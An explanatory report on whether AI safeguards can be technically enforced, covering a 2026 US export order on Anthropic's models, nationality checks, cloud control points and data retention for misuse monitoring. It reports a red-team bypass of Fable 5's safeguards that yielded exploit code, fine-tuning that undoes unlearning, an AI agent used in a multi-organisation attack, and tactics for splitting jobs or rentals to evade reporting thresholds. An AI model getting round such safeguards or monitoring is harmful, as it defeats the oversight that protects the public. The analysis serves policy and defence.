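# When required AI safeguards cannot be technically enforced on the available infrastructure

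## What a safeguard needs in order to be enforced

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by switching both models off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Governments, customers and AI companies are placing more and more conditions on the use of AI. A law may require a developer to watch for misuse, an export rule may keep advanced chips out of certain countries, and a contract may rule out certain military uses. Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. A condition is technically enforceable when a system already in place can carry it out without relying on the goodwill of the person it binds.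 Many of the conditions now in force or under discussion are not technically enforceable on the machines where the AI runs, usually because of who holds the model and who owns the machine.

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, capture what the model learned in training and determine how it turns an input into an output (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Copying the finished file costs very little, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

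Most users use a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company, which rents out servers, storage and software over the internet. Users send requests over a network and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who release weights don't release the training data or training code.

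### Five conditions

A system can technically enforce a rule only if it can recognise the attribute the rule depends on, observe the use, act on what it observes, resist tampering, and produce evidence that others can check. A safeguard can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other four.

It is hard for computers to recognize when a rule applies. Rules depend on nationality, purpose and the amount of computation behind a model, but computers register account names, payment details, network addresses and electricity use, which are at best stand-ins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering behind proposals to govern AI through its hardware, reports that software classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic.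 But nobody has systematically tested those classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, and power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Observation requires a control point, a place in a system where someone can observe or stop a use, such as a login, a server or a chip's firmware (its built-in software). Cloud companies already have one, since their billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long. But each company can observe only its own customers, and not the machines those customers own. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND of how a developer could exploit this. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations, each below a slightly higher reporting threshold.

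The system must then act when a requirement isn't met. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs a service called Bedrock through which customers use models from many developers. Some of those developers require AWS to keep prompts and outputs for possible human review. If a customer has chosen zero data retention, which means the service stores nothing after answering a request, Bedrock blocks requests to those models and returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so enforcement doesn't depend on trusting the customer. The rule works this well partly because software can read the retention setting exactly, which it can seldom do with nationality or purpose.

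Tampering matters most where the person bound by the rule also controls the machine. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that researchers have broken state-of-the-art unlearning by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on as few as ten unrelated examples. Chips have a similar weakness. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the firmware leaves them accessible.

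How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms avoiding fees or paperwork, well-resourced groups outside government, and states with their own chip laboratories. No chip will keep out a determined state that has physical possession of it. Ansari therefore argues for a tamper-evident standard, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can later find. International nuclear inspectors similarly look for signs of diversion rather than trying to make it physically impossible.

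Evidence is the condition that drafters of rules most easily forget, because a safeguard can work perfectly while nobody outside the company can tell. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported computation figures and have no independent technical way to check them. One possible remedy is attestation, in which a piece of hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. Commercial versions exist for cloud customers, but Ansari judges that versions strong enough to convince a suspicious government still need research.

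### Who holds the control point

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through the developer's login and software. The developer can refuse an account, screen prompts and outputs, keep records, fix a fault for all users at once and withdraw the model. Most rules are written as if all models run this way. Even in this setting, recognition is weak because a login reveals little about the person using it, and evidence is weak because outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them.

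On a third-party cloud, the company able to enforce a safeguard may be either the cloud provider or the model's developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers, and searches it automatically for abuse. AWS staff may read flagged content, AWS may suspend customers who break the terms, and Anthropic receives none of the content. On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", where inference means running the model. A law requiring "the developer" to monitor use would therefore apply to the company that holds the records on Microsoft's cloud, but not to the one that holds them on Amazon's.

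Some customers run the model themselves. The strictest form is an air-gapped deployment, on a network with no outside connection, even to the developer. Armies and intelligence agencies work this way. Such a deployment has an adequate control point, because the customer administers the logins, keeps the logs and can shut the model down. But this is the same customer that the developer's terms of use are supposed to bind.

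Once weights are downloaded, there is no single point from which to control their use. Many safety protocols assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that an open release removes all three abilities. The remaining safeguards are those the developer applied before release, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and those applied by websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These sites can check who downloads a file or take it down. Removal stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Someone who runs downloaded weights on rented servers is still a cloud company's customer,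 though, and the company can close the account.

Export controls take effect when chips are sold, but they depend on someone being able to verify later, when the owner has the hardware, who is using the chips, for what, and whether a middleman has moved them through a third country. Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify any of this.

### Prevention, detection and promise

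Safeguards offer three levels of guarantee. Prevention means that a system blocks the forbidden act, as when Bedrock refuses a request. Detection means that someone notices the act and responds, as when AWS searches through 30 days of stored traffic. A promise means only that someone has agreed not to commit the act, as with the licence on an open-weight model. Such a licence is often a weak promise. Özcan and colleagues recall the allegation that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

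Real safeguards mix the levels. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around the model's safeguards. It says it defends Fable 5 by trying to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and by monitoring to catch and shut down those that succeed. So a developer that advertises a block may be relying on detection for the hardest cases.

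The table gives the best level available in each setting to a regulator or developer who wants to enforce a rule that the user would prefer to break.

| Setting | Blocking a user | Monitoring use | Recalling a model | Locating hardware | Limiting computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Prevention | Detection | Prevention | Detection, by inspection | Prevention for customers; promise for the developer itself |
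| Third-party cloud | Prevention | Detection, by whichever company holds the records | Prevention | Detection, by inspection | Prevention, within one cloud company |
| Air-gapped or customer-run servers | Promise | Promise | Promise | Detection, if the customer admits inspectors | Promise |
| Downloaded weights | Promise, through the licence | Detection, only of copies posted in public | Promise, if the licence requires deletion | None | None, unless the user rents the servers |
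| Chips already sold | Promise, by the buyer | Detection, coarse, from power use | None: the owner chooses the model | Detection, by inspection and trade records | Promise |

Several cells in the table make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Blocking a user on a hosted service stops only that account, so the person can return under a false name unless the company checks identity well. Power use can reveal that a large cluster of chips is busy, but little about what it is doing. The row for customer-run servers covers only what outsiders can secure, since the customer could block, monitor and limit its own staff as firmly as any cloud company. On its own servers, the developer can cap what customers compute, but it also polices itself, so others have to trust it to limit its own training runs until someone else can measure them.

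### Five meanings of "cannot"

When a company answers that it cannot comply with a rule, the word may cover five quite different situations.

Some safeguards are impossible in principle. For example, no future invention will call back copies of a file that strangers keep on disconnected machines. Others are possible but nobody has built them yet, such as a trustworthy meter inside the chip, one of twenty hardware mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy. An estimate that Ansari cites gives leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and a further four years before enough machines would contain it. During those further four years, most chips in use would still lack the meter.

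A safeguard can also be available but conflict with another duty. Usage monitoring, the analysis of prompts and outputs to find misuse, works best with stored records, but many customers have legal or contractual reasons to refuse storage. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5 so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy harms its customer relations. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Anthropic's models on Microsoft's cloud because of how the service handles data. According to its documentation, the service may send flagged content outside Microsoft's systems for Anthropic to review, and it has no European data zone. One anonymous comment is weak evidence about banks in general, but the conflict it describes follows directly from the service's design.

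Finally, "cannot be enforced" may mean that enforcement is possible but has drawbacks we would rather not accept. Ansari, for example, rates data centre inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a great deal of labour and give no continuous view.

In a hypothetical case, a transport ministry orders a company that makes route-planning AI to prevent anyone from running its model abroad, and the company replies that it cannot.

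- If the company published the weights last year, no deadline will help. The ministry has to accept that those copies are loose, reduce the harm they can do by other means, and set conditions for the next release.
- If no reliable location check exists yet, the ministry can pay for research and fix a date for reviewing the rule.
- If new servers have the check and 40,000 older ones lack it, the ministry can apply the rule to new servers now and set a timetable for replacing the rest.
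- If the check needs travel records that privacy law orders the company to delete, engineers have nothing to contribute. A legislature or a court must decide which duty gives way.
- If the check would cost two million euros a year, the ministry has to judge whether it is worth the money, and who should pay.

The company in this story has a strong incentive to describe an expensive safeguard as impossible, because a regulator can negotiate over a high price but not over an impossibility. Those who design or sell a control have the opposite incentive and may call it ready too early. A regulator can guard against both by asking which of the five conditions fails and who, other than the interested party, has checked.

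A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much can depend on what "enforced" means. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Newsday (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court it could not manipulate its model Claude once the military had deployed it on classified networks. That inability was also its defence, since a company that cannot reach a system can hardly sabotage it. A government lawyer told the judges that the military feared "an operational veto" and restrictions hidden in the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The court upheld the label on 25 September 2026, with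 one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The two technical claims are compatible. A developer may be unable to change a model after delivery but may still have trained limits into it beforehand. An engineer could test the claimed inability by looking for any route the company could use to send in a change. Hidden limits would already be in the weights, so the customer would have to look for them by testing the model itself.

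## Restricting access by nationality, location or identity

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the US government restricted them. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

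In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

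Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic later explained that it cut off every customer because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its tests, every other model it tried, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

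### The terms on which access returned

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

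The list made the rule much easier to enforce. Instead of finding out the nationality of each employee at a listed organisation, Anthropic only had to check whether a request came from that organisation's account, which software can do exactly.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic agreed to do:

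- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. On 18 June, four members of Congress had asked him what criteria he would use to lift the restriction, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

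Anthropic published its own, more detailed list, promising the government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

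None of the published terms concerns nationality, and foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 without any new identity check. In effect, the government accepted a compensating measure, which is a different safeguard that reduces the same risk. It had wanted to keep a dangerous capability from foreign intelligence services, and it settled for making that capability harder for anyone to reach.

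### Why a location check cannot satisfy the rule

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict exports of goods and of "technology", which broadly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a controlled item. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Texas explains a controlled process to a French colleague in the same office, the explanation counts as an export to France.

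The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), and protected persons such as refugees. For everyone else, citizenship or permanent residency determines which country the technology is treated as exported to. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. Releasing technology to that person counts as an export to the UK, whether it happens in the UK, Germany or the United States. For someone with two foreign citizenships, the more recent one generally governs. If a person's status is still unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

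Lutnick's letter covered both destinations and people. A perfect location check would have handled only the part about destinations, because it can't distinguish a foreign national in Chicago from a US citizen there.

There is also a serious argument that using a model over the internet isn't an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights, design or source code.

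Commerce could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though skilled people can partly reconstruct source code from it. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

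The legal question matters for enforcement because the answer determines what a provider has to check. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a rule about them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. A rule about dangerous outputs would depend on classifiers like the one Anthropic retrained. Only a rule about access would require the provider to know every user's nationality.

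### What a provider can learn about a user

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says a typical sign-up collects an email address, an IP address and a registration form, but not the user's nationality. A provider could quickly add a question about nationality, but it would have only the user's word for the answer, and the people the rule aims to exclude have the most reason to lie.

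An IP address is the number that lets other computers send data back to a device. Internet companies hold these numbers in blocks, and commercial databases match each block to a place, so a provider can usually guess the country. But the database shows where the connection joins the public internet, which isn't always where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN) passes traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider sees that server's address. Many companies similarly send the traffic of all their offices through one gateway for ordinary security reasons.

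Payment details are harder to fake because a bank has usually checked its customer's identity. But they show the bank's country and a billing address rather than the customer's nationality, and banks in most countries serve foreigners. Free accounts have no payment details.

Identity documents come closest to what the rule requires, because a passport shows citizenship. But green-card holders have foreign passports and are exempt from the rule, so the provider would also have to ask for green cards, and for other papers from refugees. It would also need to compare the document with a live image of the user, since photographs of other people's passports are easy to obtain. Even then, the check only establishes who opened the account, and someone else may use it later. R Street adds that Lutnick's order did nothing to stop a US citizen from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer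 to a foreign national.

The table gives examples of the mistakes each check makes under the part of the order that concerned people.

| Check | What it establishes | Exempt person it could block | Foreign national it could admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on the form | What the user typed | A green-card holder who misunderstands the question | Anyone who lies |
| IP address | Roughly where the connection joins the internet | A US citizen on holiday in Spain | A Spanish student in Ohio, or a user in Spain with a VPN |
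| Payment card | The bank's country and a billing address | A US citizen who banks in Canada | A Canadian engineer with a US bank account |
| Passport | Citizenship of the person who opened the account | A refugee or a green-card holder | Anyone who borrows a verified account |
| Business contract | Which company is the customer | A US citizen working for a foreign company | A foreign employee or client of a US company |

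Business customers are the hardest case because the provider often has no contact with the people who use the model. Many companies connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request carries the company's access key. A law firm might pay for a research tool whose maker pays a cloud company to run the model. The model's developer then sees, at best, one account belonging to the toolmaker. Legion, one such customer, had built its platform on Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and had employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown.

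A developer can deal with resale in three ways. It can require business customers by contract to check their own users, though it then relies on their promises and cannot see how well they do the checks. It can require proof of a check with each request, but every company along the chain would have to change its software. Or it can supply only approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after 26 June. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. A company that embeds a model in its own product would then have to ask its clients about nationality, which it may never have had reason to do.

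### A hypothetical screening check

Even a good check performs badly against an absolute ban, because the number of users is so large. Imagine a provider with one million users, of whom 600,000 are foreign nationals. It introduces a document check that catches 99% of them and misses 1%:

1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 6,000

Six thousand foreign nationals still have access, and under an absolute ban each one is a breach by the provider. A check that missed a tenth as many would leave 600. The expected number would fall below one only if the check missed fewer than one foreign national in 600,000. With 100 million users in the same proportions, the original check would let through 600,000 foreign nationals.

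The check also makes the opposite mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of the 400,000 permitted users, 8,000 people lose access. The provider can reduce the 6,000 breaches by demanding more documents and rejecting doubtful cases, but more permitted users will then lose access. If no breaches are acceptable, the provider must reject everyone, including all 400,000 permitted users.

Suppose the law asks for reasonable measures instead. The provider must run a document check of a stated quality, follow up warning signs, and close any account it discovers should not be open. Over the next year it finds 1,500 of the 6,000 and closes their accounts. The provider has complied even though the other 4,500 stay undetected. But if 200 users had mentioned their foreign citizenship in messages to customer support and the provider had ignored them, it is liable for those 200.

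So the same check produces 6,000 breaches under an absolute ban and between 0 and 200 under the second rule. A company can obey the second rule and stay open. It also has a reason to improve its check, whereas under the ban a company that cuts its errors from 6,000 to 600 is still breaking the law.

A reasonable-measures rule doesn't improve the check, however, and the average error rate may not apply to the users who pose the greatest risk. The 1% in the example describes ordinary users. A foreign intelligence service can recruit a US citizen, buy a verified account or set up a US company, so a check that stops 99% of students and tourists might stop very few of its officers. Most of the 6,000 would be harmless, but dangerous users would be the most likely to get through. If a regulator believes that a single such user could do grave damage, it should rely on the model's own safeguards or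 keep the model off the open market, because no nationality check will be good enough.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) asks how much diligence the government expects from AI companies and how much imperfection it will accept. Lutnick did not answer either question in his June letter.

### Was compliance impossible?

R Street called compliance with the order "completely impossible" for Anthropic. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a law firm commentary, traces the shutdown to Anthropic's earlier decision not to collect users' nationality. That decision protects users' privacy, but it left the company unable to cut off only some of them. The firm argues that the order would have done far less damage if Anthropic had held that information.

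Which of them is right depends on which users we mean and how long the company had. Its own staff were easy to check, because employers in the United States must verify that each new employee may work there and so already hold papers that bear on nationality. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have been subject to the deemed export rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes. They write technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions, and they screen employees accordingly. The rules for weapons technology allow some employers to screen people by their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties, instead of by nationality.

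When an employee needs a licence, the employer applies for that person individually and encloses a résumé. BIS also expects copies of identity documents, according to Mondaq's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*. A company can do this for fifty engineers, but not for the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5.

The Mythos 5 partners were an intermediate case. There were few of them, all known to Anthropic, and each could have sorted its own employees by nationality. That would have taken days or weeks, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the partners' word.

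R Street is right about the general public on the night of 12 June, because no company could have collected and checked documents from all its users in 90 minutes. Given several months, a provider could screen most users, but this would be expensive, drive away many customers and greatly reduce privacy. Some errors would remain however long the provider had. In its own explanation, which was narrower than R Street's, Anthropic referred only to verifying nationality reliably and in real time.

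Chamberlain Hrdlicka's argument also has a gap. If Anthropic had asked for nationality at sign-up, it could have left Fable 5 running for everyone who claimed to be American. But some of those claims would have been false, and under an absolute ban each false claim would have exposed the company to penalties, so a cautious company might have switched the model off anyway. The information would have helped only if the government had accepted an imperfect filter. Storing the nationality of hundreds of millions of people also creates records that thieves can steal and governments can demand.

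Reddie notes in passing that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, because an order that cuts off every American customer attracts far more opposition than one that cuts off only foreigners. The technical claim may still be true, but this possible motive is a reason for a regulator to ask for evidence for each group of users instead of accepting a single answer for all of them.

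### Cloud customers and rented chips

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). In the United States this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which R Street points out doesn't apply to AI companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for US cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

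A KYC check would help against banned users who return under false names, but would do less to reveal hidden connections. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Such a company would pass an identity check because its name and registration are genuine. Finding the link would require investigating its owners, lenders and business partners, which takes longer and calls for more judgement.

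Rented chips pose a similar problem. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a company there can remotely rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to regulate such access, issue licences for it and impose penalties. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that it would close a dangerous loophole.

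The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The House bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. It had not become law by 25 June 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence against the June order, since Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power over remote access that it already had.

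The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle the question of legal authority but not remove the technical difficulty. It defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" over a network from anywhere other than the item's physical location. A foreign student in Boston who uses a chip in Virginia would meet this definition, so a cloud company would again need to know nationality as well as location. The bill is more forgiving than the June order in that it covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which is closer to the reasonable-measures rule in the example above. It is somewhat unclear whose negligence counts, because the phrase describes the foreign person's access, while other parts of the bill cover those who provide it. BIS would probably have to clarify this in its regulations, along with what a careful cloud company should ask its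 customers.

A customer can also avoid detection by splitting its rentals among several cloud companies. Suppose a rule requires extra checks on anyone who rents more than 8,000 advanced chips. A firm could set up three subsidiaries that each rent 7,000 chips from a different cloud company. The firm would then control 21,000 chips, even though all three cloud companies had followed the rule and had no reason to be suspicious. It would struggle to use all 21,000 for one training run, because chips that train a single model have to exchange data constantly and links between different companies' data centres are slow. But it could easily use them to run copies of a finished model, because each copy can work alone.

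To catch this, somebody has to combine the records of all three companies and trace each customer to its ultimate owner. The companies are competitors and would be reluctant to share customer lists, so a regulator would probably have to collect them. The companies would also have to record customers' names in the same way, because a computer won't match a customer listed under its trading name in one set of records and its parent's name in another.

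The same gap affects access to models. Fable 5 is available through Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Someone banned by one of these companies can apply to another, and will look like a new customer unless the companies share their lists of banned customers and check identity well enough to catch false names.

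## Monitoring use when the provider does not keep the data

An identity check can tell a provider who opened an account, but not what that person then does with the model. To find misuse, the provider has to analyse prompts and outputs, which usually takes five steps:

1. A classifier examines each request and reply, and may block it.
2. The provider stores the prompts and outputs for a fixed period.
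3. Software searches the stored text for patterns across many requests, sessions and accounts.
4. A person reads what the software has flagged.
5. The provider acts, for example by suspending the account.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store requests or responses. The classifier still works because it needs the text only while the model is answering, and the provider can still suspend accounts. But reviewers have nothing to read, and the software that looks for patterns has no past requests to search.

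A provider that offers zero data retention (ZDR) may still have a few traces of use. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. A provider can use such results to count how often an account raised concern, but not to find out what the user asked. Some content is also exempt from ZDR. Files that a customer uploads to Anthropic's file service stay there until the customer deletes them. OpenAI must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspect images for manual review even under ZDR, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

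### What 30 days of records can reveal

Suppose a provider's classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80. Requests that score between 40 and 80 are borderline. They could belong to an attack, but almost all come from people doing ordinary work, such as a programmer asking how a login page handles errors. The provider has 10,000 business accounts that each send 1,000 requests in 30 days, and about 2% of ordinary requests are borderline.

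An ordinary account therefore makes about 20 borderline requests in 30 days. One account makes 90, or three a day, and the classifier blocks none of them.

Three borderline requests in one day mean very little. About 3% of ordinary accounts would make at least three by chance, so the provider would see some 300 such accounts every day. But an ordinary account that we expect to make 20 borderline requests over 30 days would practically never make 90 by chance.

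The count still doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a security company that tests its clients' login pages might also reach 90. A reviewer would have to read the requests together to tell whether they concern clients who ordered a test or a hospital that knows nothing about it. A provider that keeps scores but no text will find out that the account is unusual but not why, and a provider that keeps nothing will miss the campaign.

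*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss the connection between those parts.

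### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic gave this reason when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. From that day it required 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models, which are much more capable than earlier models and could do more harm if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds.

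The rule changed little for most users, because Anthropic already stored their prompts. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models, but to use the new ones they had to turn on storage in a separate workspace or, on Microsoft's cloud, open a separate subscription. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after the software flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

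AWS enforced the rule in Bedrock through retention modes. Each customer chooses a mode that sets how much data storage and sharing they permit, and each model requires a minimum level. Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's mode is too strict for the model. At launch, Fable 5 worked only in the "provider_data_share" mode, under which AWS shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days.

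By November AWS had replaced this with "aws_review", a mode in which AWS itself keeps and reviews the text. The old mode still unlocks the models, but AWS no longer shares content with any developer in either mode. This addressed one of the main objections to the rule, that data left AWS. It also meant that Anthropic could no longer compare text from a suspicious Bedrock account with similar text from its own platform, so the evidence of a campaign that used both would be split between the two companies.

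A customer's administrators can also set a policy that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing a mode other than "none" (ZDR). Bedrock then blocks every attempt to use Fable 5.

### The case against retention

Many companies had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data there. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the June rule removed the main reason to use the service. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, AWS switched on the new mode the same minute the models went on sale, without warning customers' security teams. AWS had documented the policy that blocks data sharing, but in a subsection it did not announce.

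When another company starts to hold a regulated company's data, the regulated company has legal work to do. Anthropic became a sub-processor, which is another company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer had to amend contracts, update its list of sub-processors and check that it had a legal basis for each use. A commenter who works with health data pointed out that US law requires a special agreement with anyone who receives patient records. The commenter's organisation had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Lawyers and drug companies have similar duties over privileged documents and safety reports. The people whose secrets are in those files, such as patients and clients, never agreed to let an AI company store them.

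Stored text also creates risks that no access policy can remove. A thief can steal it, a court can demand it, and later management can decide to use it differently. Farris worried that US authorities could obtain European companies' prompts because Anthropic is a US company. In the terms used earlier, a working ZDR system provides prevention, since nobody can read text that no longer exists. Anthropic's log provides detection, since it shows afterwards who opened a conversation, and the company's commitment not to train on business data is a promise.

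Retention also covers many innocent people. In the example above, the provider stores 10 million requests to find 90. The 30-day retention period is also open to question. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic says it needs data "for a meaningful period of time" but never argues for 30 days in particular. In the example, a week would have been enough, because the account would have made 21 borderline requests, compared with about five expected by chance. Fainter patterns would take longer to detect. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing how many campaigns it found only after one or two weeks of records.

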